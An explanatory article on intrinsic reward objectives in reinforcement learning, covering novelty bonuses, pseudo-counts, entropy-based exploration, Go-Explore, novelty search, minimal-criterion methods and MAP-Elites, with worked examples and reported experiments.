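# Intrinsic objectives for learning agents: exploring without a task reward and without aimless wandering

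## What an intrinsic objective is and the two ways it fails

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. An engineer usually designs the reward for a specific task, using points in a video game, for example, or metres walked by a robot. When there is no task reward, an intrinsic objective rewards the program for something in its own experience, such as reaching situations it has not met before or getting better at predicting what will happen next.

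Researchers have worked on such objectives since the early 1990s but have found it hard to get useful behaviour from them. Some objectives lead the program to settle into a narrow routine and leave most of its world unexplored, while others lead it to keep changing what it does without accomplishing anything.

### Agents, policies and rewards

Researchers call the learner the *agent* and everything outside it the *environment*. The two interact in steps. The agent observes the current *state* and chooses an *action*; the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, write this down in the standard way, with a transition function $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of each next state $s'$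 and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$ for the score of each step. The agent looks for the policy that makes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

as large as possible. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The agent receives a reward for each step it takes, but it has no access to the function $R$ itself.

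A *task reward* is a score that someone outside the agent sets for doing a particular task; most papers call it extrinsic reward. An *intrinsic reward* is a score that comes from the agent's own experience, such as how new or surprising an observation is. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds the condition that the computation may use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, not hidden properties of the environment. In a maze, the task reward might be one point at the exit. An intrinsic reward might give more points for squares the agent has visited less often, which requires no knowledge of where the exit is or whether there is one. Unlike the fixed reward at the exit, this reward shrinks each time the agent visits a square. Many intrinsic rewards depend on the agent's history in this way, so the agent's own behaviour changes the rewards it is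 trying to maximise.

When both rewards exist, engineers commonly add them. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, $R^{E}_t + \beta R^{I}_t$, where $R^{E}_t$ is the task reward, $R^{I}_t$ is the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ is a weight. Engineers typically set $\beta$ by hand, and its value can strongly affect learning. The task reward in this sum gives the agent some reason to drop a useless habit. Without a task reward, the agent learns from the intrinsic term alone, and nothing corrects that term.

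The *intrinsic objective* is the whole rule that guides an agent without a task reward. It consists of the intrinsic reward, how the agent sums that reward over time, and any constraint on it. The discount factor $\gamma$ used in the sum affects how the agent explores. When $\gamma$ is close to 0, the agent in the maze steps onto whichever neighbouring square it has visited least, whereas a value close to 1 lets it cross familiar squares to reach an unexplored wing.

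Intrinsic motivation is easy to confuse with internal motivation. *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2008) distinguishes them using the example of a child doing homework. A child who works to escape punishment has an external motive. A child who works because good marks may lead to a dream job has an internal motive, since no one else is applying pressure, but it is still extrinsic because the homework serves a separate outcome. Only the child who works because they enjoy the problems has an intrinsic motive. Similarly, a robot that rewards itself for a full battery has an internal motivation but not an intrinsic one.

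### Why there may be no task reward

Sometimes nobody knows how to write down the reward. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, a 2026 review, gives the example of a dish-washing robot. The engineer starts by rewarding clean dishes per minute, then has to exclude broken ones, and later wants delicate glassware and heavy pots to count for more and the robot to save energy and keep quiet. Each wish needs a weight, and the choice of weights is arbitrary. If the robot then moves to a student canteen with no glassware, the weights are wrong.

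In other cases the reward is easy to write but too sparse to learn from. Suppose the robot scores only when every dish is clean and in the rack. Random arm movements will almost never achieve this, so every early policy scores zero and the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking them. An intrinsic reward provides a learning signal until the first success.

In the last and most ambitious case, the aim is general ability. Colas and colleagues want machines that build open-ended repertoires of skills, as children do, and no single task represents that aim. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* describes a reward signal that drives an agent to acquire knowledge or a skill with no immediate use, because it could become useful later. An engineer working with a sparse reward can eventually check whether the agent solved the task, but there is no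 such final check for general ability unless someone designs one.

### What the reward stands in for

An intrinsic reward is a measurable proxy for something harder to measure, and researchers disagree about what that something is. For example, a robot may be rewarded for seeing unfamiliar patterns of pixels, but hardly any engineer wants it to see them for their own sake.

One answer is later usefulness. Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues (2014), in *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, hold that intrinsic motivation helps animals gain knowledge and skills that they can later use for survival and reproduction. Another is knowledge. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of how the environment reacts, known as a *world model*. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World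 Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, combine the two answers by valuing experience insofar as it supports a model that can predict the outcomes of actions and guide later behaviour. Earlier studies had mostly measured how many states the agent reached or how fast its policy adapted to a new task. Keller and colleagues call these "useful proxy measurements", but neither specifies what an agent should learn about its world. Colas and colleagues treat the repertoire of skills itself as the target.

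An agent can do well on one of these targets and badly on another. For example, a robot might learn to predict exactly what it will see from every spot in a building but be unable to open a door. It would have good knowledge but poor skills, and whether its knowledge is useful would depend on what someone later asks it to do.

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, the 2026 review with the dish-washing robot, rejects the premise. It puts intrinsic motivation at the top of the hierarchy and treats food and water as means to keep it going. On one version of this view, an animal seeks the widest possible variety of future actions and states, and eats so that it can go on moving. The supporting evidence includes monkeys that gave up rewards for information with no reward attached, and rats that preferred exploring a maze to staying in a cage with free food. These findings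 count against the idea that animals explore only when they need something at that moment, but they don't explain why animals have the drive. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* repeats a plausible evolutionary reply that curiosity brings no immediate advantage but leads to skills that do. Someone building an agent for a purpose has to accept this reply, because no variety would count as useless if variety were the end itself.

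*Agent-centric learning* (2025) makes a different complaint, that intrinsic rewards keep the agent too close to its present surroundings. The agent learns what it can know or do in one environment and may overfit to it. It shapes its internal representations only as far as they help it earn reward, and not for qualities, such as being easy to recombine, that would help it learn elsewhere. The warning is fair, particularly for the later-usefulness view, because the agent may well have to use what it learned in a different environment.

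### Too restrictive, too lax

An intrinsic objective is *too restrictive* if the agent can satisfy it, or get stuck, within a narrow range of behaviour while still having much to learn. It is *too lax* if it rewards activity that teaches the agent nothing useful. *Aimless wandering* is behaviour that keeps varying without improving what the agent can later predict or do.

A child spends three days in a room full of toys. On the first day, she discovers that a drum makes a noise when she hits it, and she hits it all afternoon. On the second, she picks up every toy, drops it and goes on to the next, and by evening she can do nothing that she couldn't do in the morning. On the third, she tries the drumstick on the xylophone, notices that the long bars sound lower than the short ones, and uses this to pick out a tune. She could earn a reward for making noise just by hitting the drum, and a reward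 for touching something different would be higher on the second day than on the third. Variety alone doesn't distinguish the second day from the third, because she did many different things on both, but on the third day each discovery made the next one possible.

Real toddlers play differently depending on how many toys they have. *The influence of the number of toys in the environment* (2018) describes an experiment in which 36 toddlers played alone under supervision, once with four toys and once with sixteen. With four toys, they played in fewer separate bouts, stayed longer with each toy and used the toys in a greater variety of ways. ScienceAlert reported that they handled an average of 3.1 of the four toys and 8.6 of the sixteen. The researchers acknowledged that with sixteen toys, the children may have swapped more often simply to see what was there. The same ambiguity arises with machines,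 because a quick survey of a room looks just like aimless wandering while it is happening. Only what the child or machine can do afterwards distinguishes the two, and the experiment measured only the play itself.

Both failures occur in artificial agents. Belikov describes an agent that is rewarded for having many different, predictable effects on its surroundings. It may find a switch with many settings and never leave it, because the switch alone provides all the controllable variety the agent needs to earn its reward. A similar agent with a notebook may fill the pages with random symbols, since each symbol leaves a trace that identifies the agent's action. The agent can vary the symbols endlessly without learning anything.

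A single objective can be both too lax and too restrictive, so the two failures are not opposite ends of one scale. An agent rewarded for surprise may keep watching a screen of random static, because the static never becomes predictable (the *noisy-TV problem*). The objective is too lax because it rewards watching something unlearnable, and too restrictive because it keeps the agent from exploring anything else. Raising the reward for surprise to encourage exploration would only strengthen the agent's incentive to keep watching.

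In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) identified two ways of wasting training time that are similar to these two failures. An agent can spend time on parts of the world that its model already predicts well, or on parts where the model is unlikely to improve. His test world had 100 states, and its reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. An agent rewarded for expected improvement in its model reduced its error on the deterministic reactions up to ten times faster than random search did. Random search wanders aimlessly, and Schmidhuber wrote that it wasted time on "senseless exploration". The world was tiny by present standards, but the result shows that the choice of objective can make a large difference even when every state is easy to reach.

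Researchers disagree about whether a better reward can solve the problem in general. Schmidhuber tried to solve it by changing the reward. Belikov thinks that every reward based on information is open to traps like the switch, and that changing the agent probably won't solve the problem. He would rather change the environment, for instance by making each action use energy, so that the agent has to leave the switch to recharge. He presents this as a proposal for experiments, so it is still a conjecture.

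### A different problem from exploration and exploitation

Textbooks on reinforcement learning discuss a trade-off between *exploration* and *exploitation*. An agent facing a row of slot machines can keep playing the one that has paid best so far, or try others that may pay better. Trying them costs money now and may earn money later. Because the cost and the benefit are both measured in money, they can be compared to decide how much exploration is worthwhile.

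That question presupposes an agreed reward. Without a task reward, there is no agreed measure of value and no later stage at which the agent exploits what it found, so the problem shifts from how much to explore to what would make exploring worthwhile. An agent with an intrinsic reward still faces the textbook trade-off on a smaller scale, because once it finds a good source of novelty, it must decide whether to look for a richer one. But it could handle that decision perfectly and still end up in front of the static, because the fault is in what it is rewarded for.

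### The main families

Intrinsic objectives differ most in what they reward. *Novelty* objectives reward observations or behaviours unlike those the agent has already recorded, whether or not it could have predicted them. Objectives built on *surprise and learning* compare the agent's predictions with what happens, and reward either the error or the rate at which the error falls. *Control* objectives reward the agent for being able to bring about many distinguishable outcomes through its actions. Another family aims for *success across environments*, where a generator produces a stream of different worlds or problems that the agent must learn to handle. The most recent family relies on *judgements by language models*, which have learned from human writing something about what people find interesting or worth doing.

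Older classifications overlap with this one. Oudeyer and Kaplan distinguish knowledge-based motivation, which concerns how well the agent predicts, from competence-based motivation, which concerns how well it reaches goals it has set itself. Keller and colleagues sort 24 objectives into curiosity, entropy (roughly, novelty) and competency (roughly, control), and warn that some algorithms mix several of these. Objectives that use a language model to judge which activities are interesting fit awkwardly into the older definitions. Oudeyer and Kaplan require that a situation's interest depend on comparing pieces of information regardless of their meaning, so a search for surprise counts as intrinsic and a search for food does not. A language model's judgment depends on meaning, so it is intrinsic only in the broader sense that the score comes from the agent's experience and not from a particular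 task.

### Origins

The idea began in psychology. Around 1950 Harry Harlow and his co-workers found that rhesus monkeys would work at mechanical puzzles for long periods without any reward, which conflicted with the prevailing theory that animals act to correct bodily deficits such as hunger. Daniel Berlyne later observed that the most rewarding situations lie between the familiar and the completely new. In computing, Barto and his co-authors point to Douglas Lenat's program AM as an early example, and date the reinforcement-learning approach to Schmidhuber's work of the early 1990s. Schmidhuber's 1990 version rewarded the agent in proportion to its model's prediction errors, as Schmidhuber (2010) recounts, and the 1991 version rewarded expected improvement. Developmental robotics, which models how infants learn, applied the idea to robots, notably in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous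 Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007). Evolutionary computation, which improves populations of candidate solutions by variation and selection, arrived at a similar idea by a different route. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley dropped the task score and selected candidates for being different, because on some problems following the score leads away from the solution.

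## Rewarding novelty

The simplest way to measure novelty is to count the agent's visits to each state. The agent earns a bonus that shrinks as the count $N$ grows, usually $\beta/\sqrt{N}$, where $\beta$ is a weight. With $\beta = 1$, the first visit to a square in a maze earns 1 point, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

The bonus uses a square root because the margin of error on an average of $N$ samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent could still be about a state. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2008 algorithm that adds this bonus to the task reward and guarantees a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. The paper also cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus shrinking as fast as $1/N$ can give such a guarantee, because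 the agent stops exploring too soon.

### Counting when nothing repeats

Counts help little when observations rarely repeat. In a video game, a cloud moving by one pixel produces a new state with a count of zero. Nearly every screen is then equally novel, so the bonus doesn't guide the agent's exploration.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. Their method needs a density model, which estimates how probable each observation is, given everything the agent has seen so far. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to a screen $x$, and $\rho'(x)$ the probability it gives to the same screen just after training on it once more. If the model were really counting, one more sighting would add one to the count of $x$ and one to the total:

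$$\rho(x) = \frac{\hat N(x)}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho'(x) = \frac{\hat N(x) + 1}{\hat n + 1}.$$

Solving for the unknown count gives

$$\hat N(x) = \frac{\rho(x)\,(1-\rho'(x))}{\rho'(x)-\rho(x)}.$$

Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 0.02. If one more sighting raises that to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 2, and the screen is still fairly new. If the probability rises only to 0.021, the pseudo-count is about 20. A screen the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles screens the agent has seen.

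Bellemare and colleagues tested a novelty bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and rarely scores. Most earlier agents averaged close to zero points and never saw most of the 24 rooms in the first level. With the bonus, an agent learned to pass consistently through 15 of them within 50 million frames of training. The agent was also rewarded for its game score, so the experiment doesn't show how far it would have got with only the bonus.

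The quality of the pseudo-count depends on the quality of the density model. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), a follow-up, lists conditions the model must meet, including that it learn more slowly as training goes on. A deeper gap, which Bellemare and colleagues acknowledged, is that they did not address where the model's measure of similarity comes from. Two screens share a count to the extent that the model treats them as similar, and nothing guarantees that it groups them by anything that matters in the game.

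### Visiting every state equally often

A count bonus rewards single visits. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, instead score the whole pattern of visits that a policy produces. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that an agent with policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The agent looks for the policy with the highest entropy,

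$$H(d_\pi) = -\sum_s d_\pi(s) \log d_\pi(s),$$

which measures how evenly the visits spread. In a flat with four rooms, an agent that spends a quarter of its time in each scores $\log 4$, about 1.39. One that spends 97 per cent of its time in the kitchen and 1 per cent in each of the other rooms scores about 0.17.

The algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with any policy and estimate how often it visits each state.
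2. Set a temporary reward that is high in rarely visited states and low in common ones. (Mathematically, it is the slope of the entropy.)
3. Train a new policy on that reward alone.
4. Add the new policy to the collection with a small weight, estimate the visits of the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

The agent draws one policy at the start of a run and follows it throughout. It doesn't average the policies action by action, because the averaged policy can visit states less evenly than the original policies do, as Hazan and colleagues prove.

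For smooth measures of spread, they also prove that the number of rounds needed to get close to the best possible value doesn't depend on the number of states. Entropy is not smooth, so they substitute a smoothed version, for which the bound does grow with the number of states. Both results assume that step 3 works, and getting it to work is most of the difficulty in a large environment.

Their experiments were small demonstrations. For a car in a valley, they divided the states into a grid of 10 by 9 cells, and for a swinging pendulum, 8 by 8. The state of a simulated four-legged robot took 29 numbers to describe. They reduced these to seven, including two for its position on the floor, and divided each into 15 or 16 bands, which made about 194 million cells. The robot took only 100,000 steps per round to estimate its visits, so it could enter less than a thousandth of the cells in that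 time. It reached more distinct floor positions as the collection of policies grew, but judging whether it visited its states evenly would require choosing a grid first.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, make two criticisms of both counts and entropy. In a small space, the agent ends up visiting everything equally often, and learning stagnates. The agent in the four-room flat keeps touring the rooms after it has learned all there is to know about them, which meets its objective perfectly but is also aimless wandering. In a space too large to cover, the result depends entirely on how a person or model groups the states. A robot in a library that groups states by room can satisfy the objective without opening a book. If it groups them by exact camera image, every change in the light is a new state, so it never needs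 to leave the entrance.

### Losing the way back

Novelty rewards also have a practical weakness because the agent uses them up. Suppose a count bonus draws an agent from a hall into the left of two corridors. The *episode* (one run, from start to reset) ends when the agent is halfway down, and in the next one it happens to turn right. By the time it has finished with the right-hand corridor, it has passed through the hall and the near half of the left corridor so often that they earn too little reward to draw it back to the unexplored half. Stanley, Clune and colleagues (2020) call this *detachment* in *First return, then explore*, meaning that the algorithm loses track of interesting places to explore from.

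They describe a related problem, *derailment*, in which the agent has reason to go back but its own exploration interferes. Agents commonly explore by taking some actions at random. If this makes one step in twenty go wrong, the agent completes a route of 100 steps, all of which must be right, about 0.6 per cent of the time. An engineer can reduce the randomness, but then the agent explores little when it arrives.

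Their remedy, Go-Explore, separates returning to a known state from exploring beyond it. The algorithm keeps an archive of the states it has reached and how it reached them. It picks one, goes back there without exploring on the way, explores from that point, and adds any new states to the archive. *Go-Explore* (2019), the original paper, compares this to lighting a house one room at a time, each next to a room already lit. A second phase then trains a policy to imitate the best route under random disturbances, so that the policy no longer depends on exact repetition. Stanley, Clune and colleagues report that Go-Explore solved every Atari game on which earlier algorithms had failed to outperform humans, and improved on the best results for Montezuma's Revenge by orders of magnitude.

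*Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021), a survey, points out that Go-Explore's first phase assumes the agent can reliably return to a chosen state. A game emulator can do this by reloading a saved position, but a robot in a kitchen has to learn how to get back. Go-Explore also adds only states that are "interestingly different" from those already in the archive, so it still depends on how states are grouped.

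*Never Give Up* (2020) drives exploration through the reward, using the product of two measures of novelty. The first compares the current state with a memory of states from the same episode, so it changes with every step. The second covers the agent's whole lifetime and changes slowly. It comes from the error of a network that learns to predict the output of a fixed network with random weights, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations. A room that the agent has already crossed in this episode gives little reward, even if the agent rarely saw it in earlier episodes. The reward is higher for a room that is new to the episode, especially if the agent has rarely seen it before. The within-episode measure encourages the agent to keep moving through varied states in every episode, including familiar ones on the way to a distant frontier. However, it can also reward the agent for repeating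 the same route through the same rooms in each episode.

### Deception and novelty search

In the cases so far, novelty has helped an agent that seldom receives a task reward. Lehman and Stanley, working in evolutionary computation, studied a different problem, in which the task score is always available but leads the search away from the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this problem, called *deception*, with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull. You free your fingers by pushing them further in, so a search that keeps only the attempts that move the fingers further apart never frees them.

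Their *novelty search* takes an evolutionary algorithm and replaces the score with a measure of how unusual each candidate's behaviour is. For a population of robots it runs as follows:

1. Let every robot act, and record its *behaviour descriptor*, the few measured features by which two behaviours count as alike or different. In the maze experiments, this was the position where the robot finished.
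2. Compute each robot's novelty as the mean distance from its descriptor $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

3. If a robot's novelty exceeds a threshold, put its descriptor in the archive.
4. Breed the next generation from the most novel robots, with random changes, and return to step 1.

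With $k = 3$, a robot whose nearest neighbours finished 2, 3 and 4 units away scores 3. If later robots crowd into the same corner, finishing there soon scores almost nothing. The archive stops the population from earning novelty again by returning to a corner it had left. None of these steps uses the goal of the maze. The experimenters check separately whether a robot has reached it, so that they know when to stop.

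### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. The robot sensed nearby walls and the direction of the goal. They compared novelty search with a search that rewarded finishing close to the goal, and with one that selected robots at random. All three otherwise used the same evolutionary method, which began with simple networks and added neurons and connections over the generations.

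In the easier maze, both novelty search and goal-based search succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed an average of about 18,000 robot trials and goal-based search about 56,000. In the harder maze, dead ends led close to the goal, and the true route first led away from it. Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs there. Goal-based search did about as well as random selection, succeeding in three runs (four, according to another passage of the same paper), while random selection succeeded in four.

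Novelty search also did better than a search that rewarded distance when the task was making a simulated two-legged robot walk, though by a smaller margin than in the maze. The robot walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 simulated seconds with controllers from novelty search, and 2.88 metres with controllers from the distance-based search. At first, a robot could earn novelty by falling over in a new way. Once the population had tried the different ways of falling, a robot had to stay upright to do anything new.

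Lehman and Stanley then took two outer walls off the harder maze, so that a robot could drive out into unlimited empty space. Novelty search now succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Inside the closed maze, a robot could finish somewhere new only by getting round the next obstacle, so novelty and skill rose together. In the open, it could finish somewhere new by leaving at a slightly different angle, and there are endless angles. The objective had become too lax, although its formula was unchanged. Goal-based search did no better, with 2 successes in 100, so going back to the goal was no cure. (Lehman and Stanley suggested putting a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail requirement, on what may count as novel.)

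### How the descriptor sets the width

Removing a wall changes the range of behaviours, and so does changing the descriptor. In a closed maze of 100 squares, two robots might both finish in the north-east corner, one by driving straight there and the other by circling a pillar first. Their behaviours are the same if the descriptor records only the final position, but different if it records the whole path.

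Suppose two robots end on the same square, but one circles a pillar on the way. If the descriptor is the final position, the distance between them is zero and the detour adds no novelty. There are only 100 behaviours to find, one for each square. If the descriptor is instead the full path, sampled at four moments, the robots might be 0, 3, 2 and 0 units apart. Lehman and Stanley add up the squared distances, giving 0 + 9 + 4 + 0 = 13, so circling the pillar now counts as new, and so does circling it twice. With 20 moves and two open directions at each, there are about a million paths, and one would expect the search to spend its time on pointless detours.

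In the actual maze, Lehman and Stanley sampled the robot's position up to 200 times per run, and the search still reached the goal without a significant loss of speed. They attribute this to the search starting with simple networks, which can't produce elaborate meandering paths. The distance measure probably helps too, since it scores two paths as far apart only if they go through different parts of the maze. However, the walls were all in place, and it would be rash to expect the same result without them.

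They also tried a coarser descriptor, which merged all finishing points within the same square of a grid. With a four-by-four grid, which distinguishes only 16 behaviours, the search took about three times as many trials as before but still solved the maze. Using the distance to the goal as the descriptor worked poorly, succeeding in only 11 of 40 runs. This descriptor treats all robots that finish equally far from the goal as the same, even if they are on opposite sides of it. A robot halfway along the true route may therefore be treated like one stuck in a dead end and earn no reward. It is therefore more important for a descriptor to separate useful intermediate steps from dead ends than to distinguish many behaviours. It is hard to know whether a descriptor does this before anyone has solved the problem.

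### The case against objectives

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) draws a much broader conclusion from results like these, arguing that rewarding progress toward an ambitious objective usually prevents a search from reaching it. The steps that lead to a distant goal usually don't resemble it, as flatworms don't resemble their human descendants. A search that rewards resemblance to the goal discards those steps, and it discards more of them when the goal is more distant.

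Part of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked and could start from pictures others had published. Some of the results looked like cars, butterflies and faces. Their close ancestors mostly looked like something else, and users who tried to breed a particular object were often frustrated. When researchers made the finished pictures the target, the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again.

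This is good evidence that a fixed target can get in the way, but weaker evidence for novelty, because people chose the pictures for being attractive and not only for being different. Nobody needed the site to produce a car, and a process that finds many surprising things may still be a poor way to find one required thing.

An experiment with 360 random mazes partly supports the argument. Lehman and Stanley sorted the mazes by the length of the shortest route, from 10 to 100 steps, and found that novelty search solved significantly more of them than goal-based search did. Both did worse as the routes grew longer, and no method reliably solved more than a few of the mazes with routes above 80 steps. Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search also struggles to reach a specific distant goal, and they do not call it better than goal-based search in general. The mazes also favour novelty search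 in one respect, because the experimenters knew that the goal was a place and so described behaviour by place, which built some knowledge of the objective into the descriptor.

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty is not an objective in their field's sense of the word, which is a description of a region that the search should move towards. Novelty favours no region, and it keeps changing because it depends on what the search has already found. A common objection is that novelty is still an objective, so novelty search has abandoned nothing, but they reply that using one word for both would hide a real difference. They are right, since no corner of a maze stays rewarding once robots have filled it, whereas the goal of a goal-based search stays where it is. But the experimenter still has to decide which features of behaviour the search compares. A descriptor that recorded the number of turns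 a robot makes would reward spinning on the spot, and the robot could keep setting new records without leaving the start.

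## Novelty with a minimum requirement

When Lehman and Stanley took the outer walls off their maze, novelty search kept finding new places in the empty space outside and rarely reached the goal. The most direct remedy is to count a robot's novelty only if it passes a test, such as staying inside the maze. *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (Lehman and Stanley, 2010) introduced this method as *minimal criteria novelty search*. It is modeled on natural evolution, in which all successful organisms meet the same requirement, to survive and reproduce, in very different ways.

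### One test for everyone

*Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes a version of novelty search in which a candidate keeps its novelty score if it meets a minimum requirement and gets zero if it doesn't. Suppose three robots have novelty scores of 9, 4 and 2, and the first fails because it drove out of the maze. Its score drops to zero, so the algorithm breeds from the other two. It favours the robot with a score of 4 even if the one with 2 finished nearer the goal. In two maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley found solutions more consistently with this method than with plain novelty search or with a search that rewarded task performance.

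The method depends on some robots passing the test, because every robot that fails scores zero, whether it barely failed or never moved. If one random robot in 100,000 passes, a population of 250 will need about 400 generations to produce the first. Until then, the algorithm picks parents at random. The experimenter may therefore have to find a passing robot by some other search and seed the population with it. With a harder test, more of the problem has to be solved before the search for novelty can begin.

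### How strict the test should be

*How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) varied the test in an artificial world called Chromaria. Each creature has a coloured body and a neural network that steers it. To reproduce, it must move away from its birthplace and plant itself where the colours of the ground resemble its own. Its body then becomes part of the ground, so each success changes where later creatures can plant themselves. The first creature had to be able to pass the test, so it came from a preliminary search.

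Soros and colleagues set the required colour match at 95, 87.5 or 75 per cent, or let every creature reproduce no matter what it did. They ran the world 50 times, for 350,000 reproductions each, and measured variety by sorting the creatures' colours into 216 bins. At 95 per cent, an average run filled 51 bins and the world hardly changed. An average run filled about 179 bins at 87.5 per cent and all 216 at 75 per cent.

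Runs with no test also filled all 216 bins, as many as the runs with forgiving tests. But the creatures started crashing into walls, and eventually none of them tried to plant, although any attempt would have succeeded. With a test of any strictness, the share of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled over a run. The runs without a test are a clear case of aimless wandering, since the colours stayed varied while the behaviour decayed. They are also an extreme case, because even creatures that did nothing had offspring, so these runs don't show how weak a test could be and still prevent the decay.

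Adding a minimum requirement can also reduce variety much more than changing its level does. *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) describes a search for novel houses in a simulation game, with a minimum quality score of 0.2, 0.1 or none. The search found about 62 novel houses with either minimum and 181 without one. But the average quality without a minimum was only 0.033, so most of the extra variety probably came from poor houses.

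One way to avoid choosing a level in advance is to let it rise during the search. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a method that starts with a threshold low enough for every candidate to pass. In each generation $g$, it updates the threshold $mc$ by

$$mc_g = mc_{g-1} + \max\bigl(0,\ (v_g - mc_{g-1})\,S\bigr).$$

Here $v_g$ is a score taken from the current population, such as the median, and $S$ sets how fast the threshold rises toward it. If the threshold is 0.2, the median is 0.6 and $S$ is 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.4. If the median then falls to 0.3, the threshold stays at 0.4. No one needs to seed the search, but the formula uses a task score, which an agent without a task reward doesn't have. If the score is closeness to the goal, the rising threshold can also bring back deception by excluding robots whose route first leads away from the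 goal.

### Two populations that test each other

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) let the test change along with the candidates by evolving a population of mazes alongside a population of agents that navigate them. An agent may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one agent solves it. If a mutation adds a wall to a maze and an agent can still get through, the new maze stays and may have offspring with more walls. If the wall blocks every route, the maze has no offspring.

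The algorithm doesn't measure novelty, so it needs neither a behaviour descriptor nor an archive. In a single run, Brant and Stanley obtained increasingly complex mazes with a broad range of layouts and successful routes through them. This is encouraging because a poor descriptor can ruin the results of ordinary novelty search.

However, neither requirement asks for a harder maze. A population of easy mazes and agents that solve them would satisfy both indefinitely, so any increase in difficulty has to come from the way mutation changes the mazes. The agents could also all qualify on the same easy maze. A later version of the method prevents this by limiting how many agents can use any one maze to qualify. (POET, a related algorithm, sets limits on how easy or hard a new environment may be.)

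### Competing only with similar candidates

A single threshold works badly when candidates have very different capacities. If the test is running speed, no single threshold can challenge a cheetah without eliminating every ant. *Quality-diversity* methods avoid the problem by making each candidate compete only with others like it.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, applied this to simulated creatures whose bodies and controllers evolved together. They described each creature by its height, its mass and its number of active joints. A creature's novelty was its distance from its 15 nearest neighbours in these three features, and its local competition score was the number of those neighbours that travelled less far. A tall creature that hops two metres and beats 12 of its 15 neighbours scores 12, even if squat creatures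 elsewhere in the population travel fifty metres. The algorithm keeps the scores separate and favours creatures for which no rival is better on one score and at least as good on the rest.

They compared four set-ups over 15 runs each:

- Rewarding distance travelled usually led to a single body plan.
- Rewarding only novel bodies produced many shapes, none of which could move effectively.
- Rewarding novelty together with distance, with every creature competing against every other, produced the best single traveller but again mostly one body plan.
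- Novelty with local competition produced about as much variety as novelty alone, and the creatures could move. One run could contain worm-like crawlers, one-legged hoppers and four-legged walkers at the same time.

Local competition produced variety, but its best traveller did not get as far as the best from competition among all creatures. The comparison also has a small flaw. All four set-ups rewarded genetic diversity, but only the last applied that reward locally, which may account for some of the variety.

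### A grid of niches

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, simplified the idea by dividing the space of features into a fixed grid. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best candidate found so far in each cell, called the *elite*:

1. Generate some random candidates, measure the features and performance of each, and put each in its cell. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
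2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its elite.
3. Measure the copy's features and performance.
4. If the copy's cell is empty, put it there. If not, keep whichever of the two performs better, then return to step 2.

A search for fast walking robots might sort them into three bands of height and two of weight, which makes six cells. The initial random robots fill three of these cells, with speeds of 3, 1 and 2.

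In the first generation, the algorithm makes three copies. A copy of the short, light robot turns out heavy, with a speed of 1, and takes an empty cell. A copy of the medium, light robot reaches a speed of 4 and replaces its parent, which had a speed of 1. A copy of the tall, heavy robot reaches a speed of only 1, and the algorithm discards it because it is slower than its parent.

In the second generation, a copy of the medium, light robot turns out tall, with a speed of 2, and fills another empty cell. A copy of the short, heavy robot reaches a speed of 3 and replaces its parent. A copy of the short, light robot turns out medium in height and also reaches 3, but the robot already in that cell reaches 4, so the copy is discarded.

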